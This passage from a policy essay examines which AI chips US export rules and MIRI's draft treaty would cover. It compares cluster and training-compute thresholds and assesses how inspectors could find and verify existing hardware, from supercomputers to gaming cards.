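A manufacturer could also get under a speed threshold by splitting a fast chip into two slower ones. Measuring speed per square millimeter of silicon prevents this, because halving both speed and area leaves the ratio unchanged. But chips get denser with each manufacturing generation, so a density test lets old hardware through. It also lets through many CPUs, which use much of their area for things other than arithmetic.

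Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors at a chip factory could recognize current AI chips by their matrix circuits and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack next to the processor. A test for HBM alone would catch V100s, A100s and the cards in Frontier. It would also catch Fugaku's processors and the Agilex FPGA, which matter much less for training. It would miss gaming cards, which use a cheaper kind of memory, and most server CPUs, which use ordinary memory modules.

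A test of interconnect speed also misses gaming cards, and manufacturers can easily design around it. Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the A100's interconnect without reducing its arithmetic speed.

A treaty could cover only chips that sellers market for data centers. This would spare gamers, but it would rely on the seller's label, even though the RTX 4090 gaming card uses the same chip as the L40 data-center card.

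The last option is to limit the total computing power in one cluster, whatever type of chip it uses. No other test covers a large collection of slow hardware. But inspectors would have to know what is in a building to apply the limit, and many ordinary companies own enough servers to exceed a low one.

### The US formulas and thresholds

The US export test combines speed, density and intended market. It dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

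TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed manufacturers usually print on a data sheet. MacTOPS leaves out the speedup from skipping zeros. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations per second, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

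The second formula is

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimeters.

A chip needs a license for export to China if it falls into either of two tiers, and it can qualify for each tier in two ways.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

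Exporters can sometimes ship lower-tier chips after notifying the bureau, without a full license. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

The next table shows the results of the test for the main kinds of hardware. Nvidia publishes the areas of its chips, but the Xeon areas are third-party estimates.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Within the thresholds? |
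|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | no |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | yes, upper tier |
| RTX 4090 | 330 × 16 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | yes, upper tier |
| 56-core Xeon with AMX | 115 × 16 | 1,840 | about 1,600 | 1.2 | no |
| 128-core Xeon with AMX | 262–419 × 16 | 4,200–6,700 | about 2,300 | 1.8–2.9 | on paper, yes |
| Agilex 7 FPGA | 89 × 8 | 712 | not published | | no |

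The V100 is too slow for the two routes that require a TPP of 4,800 or 2,400. It is fast enough for the other two, but its density of 2.5 is below the 5.92 and 3.2 they require. A treaty that copied these thresholds would therefore cover none of the 27,000 V100s in Summit. The gap is fairly small, though. If V100s last five years on average, those still working worldwide total between 6,000 and 15,000 H100e, well short of the 40,000 that the reference run needs.

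The A100 exceeds the speed threshold by only 4%, presumably because officials chose the number with that chip in mind. The RTX 4090 exceeds it by 10%, but only because the formula uses its speed with 16-bit accumulation. With the 32-bit accumulation that training usually needs, its TPP would be 2,640, low enough for a gaming card to be exempt.

At its base clock of 2 GHz, the 128-core Xeon would fall into the lower tier, and from about 2.3 GHz it would reach the upper one. This is surprising, since Scher and Thiergart expected export-control criteria to exclude most CPUs. The smaller Xeon would enter the lower tier at about 2.8 GHz. These results come only from the formula, and Intel's official classification may differ. The FPGA is far below every threshold, whatever its area.

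A threshold of 4,800 TPP would cover most of the accelerators in the larger supercomputers, including those in Frontier (about 6,100) and China's CNIS (about 7,500). It would also cover Huawei's Ascend 910B (about 5,100). It would not cover the processors in OceanLight (about 900) or Fugaku (about 220), although either machine could exceed the strictest training limit within a year.

### Revisions since 2022

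The first version of the rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a speed score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions. The A800 met only the first because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it in China. The October 2023 revision dropped the link test and added a density test. It also simplified the calculation, after one commenter complained that only a few specialists could understand the original rule.

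Nvidia adapted again by selling Chinese gamers a slower card, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is about 7.7, so it would need a license if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. At 40% utilization, about 270,000 of these cards could complete the reference run in a year.

Nvidia offered the H20 for data centers, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Its memory bandwidth was higher than the H100's, which made it well suited to running finished models. The US government began requiring export licenses for the H20 in April 2025, after it had already restricted exports of HBM.

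The export-control test for chips consists of two short formulas, but it has needed regular maintenance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected and clarified the rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected the license table for advanced chips again the following February.

The United States has also tried to limit the total computing power that countries can import. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule aimed at "large clusters" of advanced chips and at the most advanced AI models. It would have limited most countries to importing chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over three years. That equals about 50,000 H100s, slightly more than the reference run needs. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

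The latest major change loosened export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials will refuse a license for China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between a chip and its memory, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, meets both conditions. AMD's MI325X does too.

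Officials decide case by case whether to allow exports to China. A maker may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s under the rule. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this would be enough for 22 reference runs a year. The earlier estimate for all the old and general-purpose hardware that one large state might gather was around 50,000 H100e.

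It is unclear how many H200s China will buy. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary. The firm also describes a 25% tariff on chips within two narrow ranges of total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. CNAS found that only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the tariff and the new license policy.

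Thresholds written to fit particular products are probably a poor model for a treaty. They suit a government that wants to control which new chips cross its border and can change the rule whenever it likes. But they do nothing about the chips a country already has, and a treaty would have to remain effective for years while manufacturers design products to fall just below the thresholds.

### MIRI's definitions and limits

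MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement relies mainly on totals. It defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves the precise definition to an annex. The category includes GPUs and TPUs, and may also include other hardware that owners can "effectively" repurpose.

The duty to register applies to clusters with more than 16 H100e. The report counts an H100 as 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, which puts the threshold at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or a combined TPP of 253,440. The current draft uses 989 trillion, which gives 15,824 trillion and 253,184. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits per second is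 slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any home internet connection.

Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities. They would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, links and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. This matters for older accelerators because companies often retire chips that still work.

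The draft sets three limits on training:

| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 1e22 | inspectors must approve the run and its methods |
| Post-training threshold | 1e23 | ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| Strict threshold | 1e24 | ban on all other training runs |

The separate limit for existing models exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can no longer recall these models, but they could stop developers from improving them substantially.

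In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, because many small clusters, each below the computing limit, might otherwise train one model together. This limit affects older accelerators more than new ones because the older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The table shows how many chips of each kind are needed to reach each limit. The last column gives the 16-bit capacity at whichever limit is reached first.

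| Chip | Computing limit | Memory limit | H100e at the first limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 51 | 16 | 5 |
| V100 (32 GB) | 127 | 40 | 5 |
| MI250X (Frontier) | 41 | 10 | 4 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 53 | 8 |
| 56-core Xeon with AMX | 138 | none | 16 |

The memory limit cuts the maximum size of an unregistered cluster of A100s or V100s by about two-thirds. It has no effect on RTX 4090s, which reach the computing limit first. The computing limit allows fewer 4090s than the 96 given earlier, because TPP counts the card at twice its useful training speed.

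The draft applies the memory limit to "accelerator memory", while MIRI describes it as a limit on high-bandwidth memory. Either wording should exclude the ordinary memory of a CPU server. If ordinary memory counted, a single large database server could require registration.

### "Designed primarily for AI computations"

Taken alone, this phrase excludes many chips that can train models. For example, Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 primarily for games, AMD designed the MI250X largely for scientific computing, and Intel designed its Xeons for general use. Whether the treaty would cover these chips therefore depends on the rest of the draft, which is less clear than a treaty would need to be.

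Scientific GPUs are the easiest chips for a treaty to cover, because the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that a state must register. This includes Frontier and El Capitan and, by its plain meaning, machines without accelerators, such as Fugaku, OceanLight and LineShine. An operator would find it hard to argue that a machine is exempt because it was bought for climate research.

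The draft names GPUs as AI chips, which includes gaming cards even though they fail the test of primary purpose. Most gamers would stay under the limit of 16 H100e, since hardly anyone owns 48 RTX 4090s. An internet café or esports arena might own that many, and would then have to register and perhaps move its cards to a declared data center. Exempting such places would be reasonable, but it would again mean relying on what an owner says the cards are for.

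The draft is ambiguous about whether it covers ordinary server CPUs. In their notes, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and say that a cluster above the limit needs monitoring if its owners could configure its chips to train or run AI. CPUs with matrix units meet that condition, and so do CPUs without them, though only in very large numbers. On this reading, 69 servers with two 56-core Xeons each would need to be registered.

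Other parts of the draft only make sense if most CPUs are not AI chips. Under it, states should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated non-AI hardware, and may trade non-AI chips freely with other parties to the agreement. If every modern server CPU were an AI chip, hardly any data-center hardware would count as non-AI.

The treaty's annex would have to settle which chips are covered, and it could set a separate limit for CPUs. At the speeds measured so far, a training run of 1e24 FLOP would take a year on about 800 servers, each with two 56-core Xeons. A limit of a few hundred servers would exempt many smaller companies but still cover the fleets that could plausibly break the ban. Whether FPGAs are covered probably depends on how the treaty's word "effectively" is read, since nobody has trained a large language model on them.

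### Whether 16 H100s is too low

In the online debate about the draft, one critic called the cluster limit a bit too low. He calculated that 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need almost 2,000 years for a training run of 5e26 FLOP. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, he suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would take about 50 years to match the frontier. He added that 16 H100s don't have enough memory to train a frontier model.

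A defender of the draft replied that the two sides were mostly assuming training runs of different sizes. The draft bans runs above 1e24 FLOP, and the critic's calculation used a run 500 times larger. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s could reach the limit in two years. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Some capable recent models used only a few times more compute than the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5e24.

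They also expect better algorithms to make small clusters matter. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the critic's tenfold improvement takes only about two years. After about seven years, 16 H100s could match the reference run's capability within a year of training. With 64 H100s, that point would come after about six years. At that rate, quadrupling the limit shortens the protection by little more than a year, and even a limit of 16 doesn't provide lasting protection. Whether governments can slow algorithmic progress matters more than which of the two limits they choose.

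By the draft's own standards, its limit of 16 H100e for unregistered clusters is also arguably too high. At 40% utilization, 16 H100e deliver 1e23 FLOP, the limit for further training of existing models, in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's more optimistic assumptions. An unregistered cluster could therefore be used to breach the ban on improving existing models, though it would be too slow for a practical breach of the ban on large new runs. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit may have to fall to 8 H100e, but that would only double these times, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find.

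The burden on chip owners is a weaker argument for a higher limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. It would affect universities and small companies more, but they could still own their chips, house them in a declared facility, and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### Tightening the limits over time

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve. Ordinary chips get faster, so a threshold set just below the best accelerator of 2020 already covered a gaming card in 2022 and may now cover server CPUs. Keeping ordinary chips out would mean raising the threshold. But better algorithms make each operation more useful, which is a reason to lower it. A treaty may therefore have to raise its speed threshold for single chips while lowering its limit on clusters.

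The draft gives the first decision to its technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body. The staff would test models trained with between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP to see what a given amount of compute can achieve, and propose new limits when the results change. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the body could change the training limits or the cluster size immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

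This is faster than amending a treaty, which can take years, but either government could veto a stricter limit that the staff considered urgent. That is a serious weakness if one of them has more unregistered hardware than the other. The veto also prevents either government from loosening the limits alone. The US export rule has no such protection. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the H200 decision, which allowed faster chips, by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

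Tightening a limit slowly is also risky. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the short notice it gave in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A treaty body that debated a lower cluster limit for months would give owners similar warning. A timetable agreed in advance would avoid the debate, but everyone would still know the dates. It would also not account for sudden advances. For example, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

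Scher and colleagues don't expect lower thresholds to be enough, so their draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They suggest the restrictions might have to extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. If the restrictions failed and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to fall below a single H100 after two and a half years and below a single RTX 5090 after a little over three. Governments would then have to monitor individual gamers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

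## How much of this hardware inspectors could reach

A treaty can cover any chip, but inspectors still have to find it and check what it is doing. Most proposed methods for doing this assume large numbers of new data-center chips. It is too late to track the production of hardware already sold, so inspectors would depend on old records, visits to buildings, devices attached from outside and people willing to talk.

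### Sales records and declarations

Sales records work best for new chips because so few companies make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC. Inspectors who know a chip's owner still may not know which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to a company, but its search for facilities, which covered only large sites, had located just 15% of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes more than 500 systems found in public sources, an estimated 10 to 20% of what exists.

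Records also miss illegal sales. From indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI found evidence that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted to China, less than half of its median estimate for all smuggling.

Inspectors could at least check a declaration of older chips against sales totals. China legally bought about 319,000 A100s and A800s, so they could ask what had happened to any it did not declare. But the government could answer that the missing chips had worn out. If A100s last five years on average, 31% to 41% of all those sold have already failed. At that rate, China would have lost 31,000 to 41,000 H100e, up to a full reference run, although the true figure is probably lower because the A800s are fairly new. MIRI's rule that officials must certify a chip's destruction would not help with chips that owners scrapped before the agreement.

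Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing hardware to enter a monitoring system through declarations. The United Nations paper warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Declarations are still useful because they make an undeclared cluster a violation, whatever the owner was using it for.

### Finding the buildings

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This works for almost any hardware, but inspectors need permission to enter and must know where to go.

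Satellites can find the larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test images. The four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center, roughly 10,000 H100s, usually has rows of cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 megawatts the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

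Old hardware is easier to find this way because it uses more electricity for the same amount of training. The table shows the largest training run a site could complete in a year at two power levels. It uses the utilizations assumed earlier and adds 43% to the chips' power for everything else, the overhead implied by 10,000 H100s drawing 10 megawatts in total.

| Hardware | One-year run at 10 megawatts (FLOP) | One-year run at 0.1 megawatts (FLOP) | 10-megawatt sites needed for the reference run |
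|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3e26 | 1.3e24 | 4 |
| A100 | 6.9e25 | 6.9e23 | 7 |
| V100 | 3.7e25 | 3.7e23 | 14 |
| RTX 4090 | 3.2e25 | 3.2e23 | 15 |
| 56-core Xeon with AMX | 1.3e25 | 1.3e23 | 40 |

A state using V100s would therefore need 14 sites, each below the size that satellites reliably detect, while a state using H100s would need four. But a single site of that size could exceed the 1e25 limit with any of this hardware. To enforce a limit of 1e24, inspectors would have to know about sites a hundred times smaller.

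Electricity records can help inspectors narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock, so inspectors can use the records to choose places to visit but not to identify training. If a state actively hides its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could go undetected.

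### Monitoring chips that were not built for it

Meters built into chips would suit a treaty well, but they will come too late for existing hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such meters need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. They would therefore be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest, when today's H100s will be old chips without meters. The H100 does have counters for its operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access them.

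Equipment attached from outside is more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds that owners could add to existing chips. One copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the work the owner has declared. The other measures power and similar signals to estimate how much computing took place, while inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. Both need further research, and Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around them until that research is done. They also confined their study to thousands of high-end AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices would work on every kind of older chip.

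*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware.

Software can also recognize training from its pattern of power, network and memory use, though power data alone is not enough to distinguish it from a climate simulation. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it.

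### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can expose a project on any hardware. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple enough to set up now, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each participant independently had a 1% annual chance of reporting the project, a project with 50 people would have a 39% annual chance of exposure, and one with 300 people would have a 95% chance. Real participants are not independent, because governments choose them for loyalty and can threaten them. Old hardware should still increase the number of witnesses, since it requires more machines, more repairs and more software specialists.

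### Which methods work for which hardware

| Hardware | Records | Finding and counting | Monitoring the work | Potential witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current accelerators | Good: few makers, recent sales | Good at large sites | Promising: external devices, later built-in meters | Many at large sites |
| V100s and A100s | Patchy: early sales, resale and scrapping | Good at large sites | External devices only | Many, because of frequent repairs |
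| Public supercomputers | Good: owners publish details | Easy: known addresses | Good: job logs and repeat runs | Many scientists and outside engineers |
| Classified supercomputers | Good for the purchase | Location known, entry doubtful | Only by special arrangement | Few, all with clearances |
| Gaming cards in data centers | Possible for bulk orders | Good at large sites | External devices only | Suppliers and technicians |
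| Gaming and former mining cards in homes | Poor: shop and private sales | Impractical: too many homes | Too intrusive | Very many owners |
| Server CPUs | Good at cloud companies | Easy to find, hard to tell apart by use | Billing records | Cloud staff |
| FPGAs | Patchy: many ordinary uses | Hard: often inside other equipment | Untested | Few specialists |

Billing records are the most practical check on CPUs. Cloud companies already record which machines a customer uses and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for automatic warnings when a customer approaches a limit, which wouldn't require anyone to look at the customer's data. A run of 1e24 FLOP on 800 Xeon servers would take about seven million server-hours, which would be hard to miss in a bill. The check fails if the company is helping the government to cheat, or if the government uses its own servers.

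### A public supercomputer

The difficulty at a public supercomputer such as Frontier or Alps is accounting for enough of the machine's time to rule out a covert training run. A run of 1e24 FLOP would take 0.7% of Frontier's year at the utilization measured for a trillion-parameter model. It would take 0.9% of the year on Alps at the speed measured for Apertus, and about 15% on Fugaku, which is much slower. An audit that left 1% of Frontier's time unexplained could miss a violation.

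The operator's job log would be a good place to start, because it lists who used which nodes and for how long. Inspectors could compare the log with power readings, since nodes listed as idle should draw much less electricity than nodes in use. They could then examine the largest jobs. If a machine ran 2,000 large jobs a year and software wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent ones, inspectors would have about 100 false alarms a year to check. That seems manageable at a center where most scientists intend to publish their work anyway.

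Repeating a small part of a declared run would not take much hardware. One-thousandth of the Apertus run is 6.7e21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 12 days. The trusted cluster should preferably use the same type of chip as the original machine, so that rounding differences do not obscure the comparison.

At machines that exist partly to train AI, such as Lux, inspectors would have to add up each project's FLOPs, including those from runs that users stopped and later resumed.

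### A classified weapons-laboratory machine

El Capitan's users simulate nuclear weapons, so even its job log might reveal secrets. Arms control has a partial solution called managed access, in which inspectors enter a sensitive site but see only what they need for a particular check. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state cover equipment and remove secret papers before inspectors enter.

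At El Capitan, the laboratory might cover its screens and let inspectors count the cabinets and seal the doors so that hardware couldn't be added without a record. A device that both sides had examined could check the workload by analyzing measurements inside the building and reporting only whether any job looked like prohibited training. The laboratory would worry that the device leaked secrets, and the inspectors would worry that it was being fed false data. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons, but only if states work well in advance to develop secure checks that protect secrets.

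*Article VII* of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, would let inspectors treat sites differently according to how sensitive they are and how likely they are to be used for AI. It also suggests limiting chips' numerical precision to separate AI from other work. A weapons laboratory that runs its simulations in 64-bit arithmetic might accept a lock on 16-bit arithmetic, though inspectors would have to verify the lock.

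Such a lock would slow training considerably but would not prevent it. El Capitan's 64-bit speed in the ranking data is about a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak. With the lock, and at Frontier's utilization, all of El Capitan could still do 2.8e25 FLOP in a year and would pass the 1e24 limit in 13 days. A tenth of the machine would pass it in a little over four months. The lock would protect against a reference run, which would take the whole machine about 18 years, but not against smaller runs that still exceed the limit.

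If a laboratory refused access, the treaty could treat the refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues say happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But the United States and China would probably both have machines to protect, and might prefer to exempt one each. Exempting a machine like El Capitan would leave enough compute for between half a reference run and a whole one unmonitored every year. The exemption would be hard to justify at a limit of 1e24, because the machine could exceed that in less than a day.

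### Gaming cards in private hands

Registering 150 to 200 million gaming cards would mean recording the owners of mostly slow cards in people's homes, and the register would go out of date whenever someone sold one. A treaty could instead require reports of bulk purchases of the fastest cards. Nvidia sells its chips to card makers, which supply distributors and shops, so sellers could report any customer who bought more than 48 RTX 4090s, the most that fit within MIRI's cluster limit. They would have to add up each final customer's purchases rather than look at single orders.

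Bulk-purchase records would be most useful against large projects. The reference run needs 240,000 cards, and sellers would probably notice a purchase that large even if it went through many companies. The finished data center would draw around 150 megawatts, well above the minimum satellites can detect. A run of 1e24 FLOP needs only 480 cards and about 0.3 megawatts. Sellers might still report the purchase, but without a visit, inspectors would find it hard to distinguish from an order for a film studio or a chain of internet cafés.

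The records would not cover the 1.5 to 2 million 4090s and 5090s already sold, and second-hand sales would be harder to trace. For cards still in private homes, inspectors would mostly have to rely on owners noticing what their computers were doing.

### What AI 2040's 98.5% includes

The most ambitious tracking estimate is in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. Under the plan, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. They would find most of these chips in giant data centers, trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and then move the chips to sites that both sides can inspect.

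The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's "AI-relevant compute" without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5%, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range. That figure also depends on the American government carrying out the plan well, and the AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

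In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. That is only 0.25% of the world's total of around 200 million at the start of 2029, but it would be enough for 12 reference runs a year. The supplement's median estimate was reportedly higher, at 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. If 1.5% of the chips sold by mid-2026 escaped tracking, they would amount to about 465,000 H100e, nine times the central estimate for everything else that one large state could pool.

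These figures almost certainly exclude ordinary CPUs and probably most gaming cards. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by the same team, defined AI-relevant compute as chips above a minimum TPP and contrasted them with CPUs. Most gaming cards are probably excluded because the tracking methods described for the 98.5% suit data-center chips, and *AI 2040* estimates consumer devices separately. A TPP minimum alone would not exclude every gaming card, since the RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100. The figures presumably include A100s, but whether they include V100s depends on the minimum the team set.

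The percentage of the world's compute that the two governments locate would be a poor guide to how much old hardware they have found. Even on the longest lifespan estimate, the surviving V100s and A100s total 640,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the 200 million in the scenario. The governments could miss all of them and still locate more than 98.5% of the world's compute.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If that is right, a treaty can work for a while despite some hidden hardware. But *Introducing Plan A* also warns that such a deal becomes impossible to verify once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model. Old hardware would matter much more then, because so many organizations own enough of it.

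### Objections to watching more computers

MIRI expects whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to expose any large pool of consumer hardware. That is plausible when thousands of private owners take part, but less plausible for a government data center with a few dozen loyal staff.

Critics doubt that governments should control so much computing. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the fear of an authoritarian system among the ten most common criticisms of Plan A. He replies that large problems often justify real downsides and that the plan's authors tried to limit them.

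Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed rules with those for medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The author expects AI chips to become perhaps a few percent more expensive and the chip industry to go from about average to among the most heavily regulated 5%. The regulation ranking is a loose guess, as he estimated a rise from the 40th to the 75th percentile of American industries, while a chip expert he consulted estimated a rise from the 20th to the 95th. The article also argues that the United States already imposed several similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on customers, without much public protest.

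The comparison with controlled medicines is reasonable for chip factories and data centers, but weaker for consumer hardware. Pharmacies also record each patient who buys a controlled medicine, and doing the same for gaming cards would create the register of private owners that critics fear. The article acknowledges that the rules for medicines cause shortages and a lot of paperwork.

Another privacy objection, raised by a critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan would let governments tap the data passing through AI data centers. If most businesses and people come to depend on AI, such taps could expose almost everything they do. The plan would let a limited number of chips serve consumers without keeping their data, but the critic saw little to stop a government from dropping that protection. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would probably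 be worse under most of the alternatives and that the plan could work with much more private use. That reply does not really address the worry that a government might ignore the rules. Baker and colleagues also recognize the danger of abuse, and suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The loss of privacy depends on which hardware a treaty adds. The table uses the earlier worldwide estimates and counts only capacity usable for training.

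| Addition to the treaty | What inspectors would have to follow | Usable H100e | H100e per machine, chip or card | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supercomputers | 14 machines | 105,000–216,000 | 7,500–15,000 | Protecting state secrets |
| V100s and A100s | 0.3–2.5 million chips | 81,000–640,000 | 0.26–0.27 | Tracing resold chips |
| RTX 4090s and 5090s | 1.5–2 million cards | 160,000–420,000 | 0.1–0.2 | Purchase records, or privacy if it includes homes |
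| CPUs with matrix units | 16–24 million chips | 400,000–620,000 | 0.025 | Checks on ordinary businesses |
| Former Ethereum cards | 6–14 million cards | 75,000–175,000 | 0.013 | Searching private homes |

Supercomputers would be by far the easiest to add to inspections, because 14 agreements would cover as much capacity as rules for hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of the useful V100s and A100s are probably still in data centers, where inspectors looking for newer chips could count them on the same visit. CPUs offer similar capacity, but inspectors would have to track about ten times as many chips for each H100e. It would make more sense to check large cloud companies than every office with a server room.

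The number of inspection teams needed depends mainly on the training limit. If each team could make 100 visits a year, three to 13 teams could visit every known data center above 10 megawatts annually. Covering those above 0.1 megawatts would take 100 to 300 teams. A single site below 0.1 megawatts could not complete a run of 1e24 FLOP in a year on any hardware in the power table except H100s, but a state could still divide the run among several sites.
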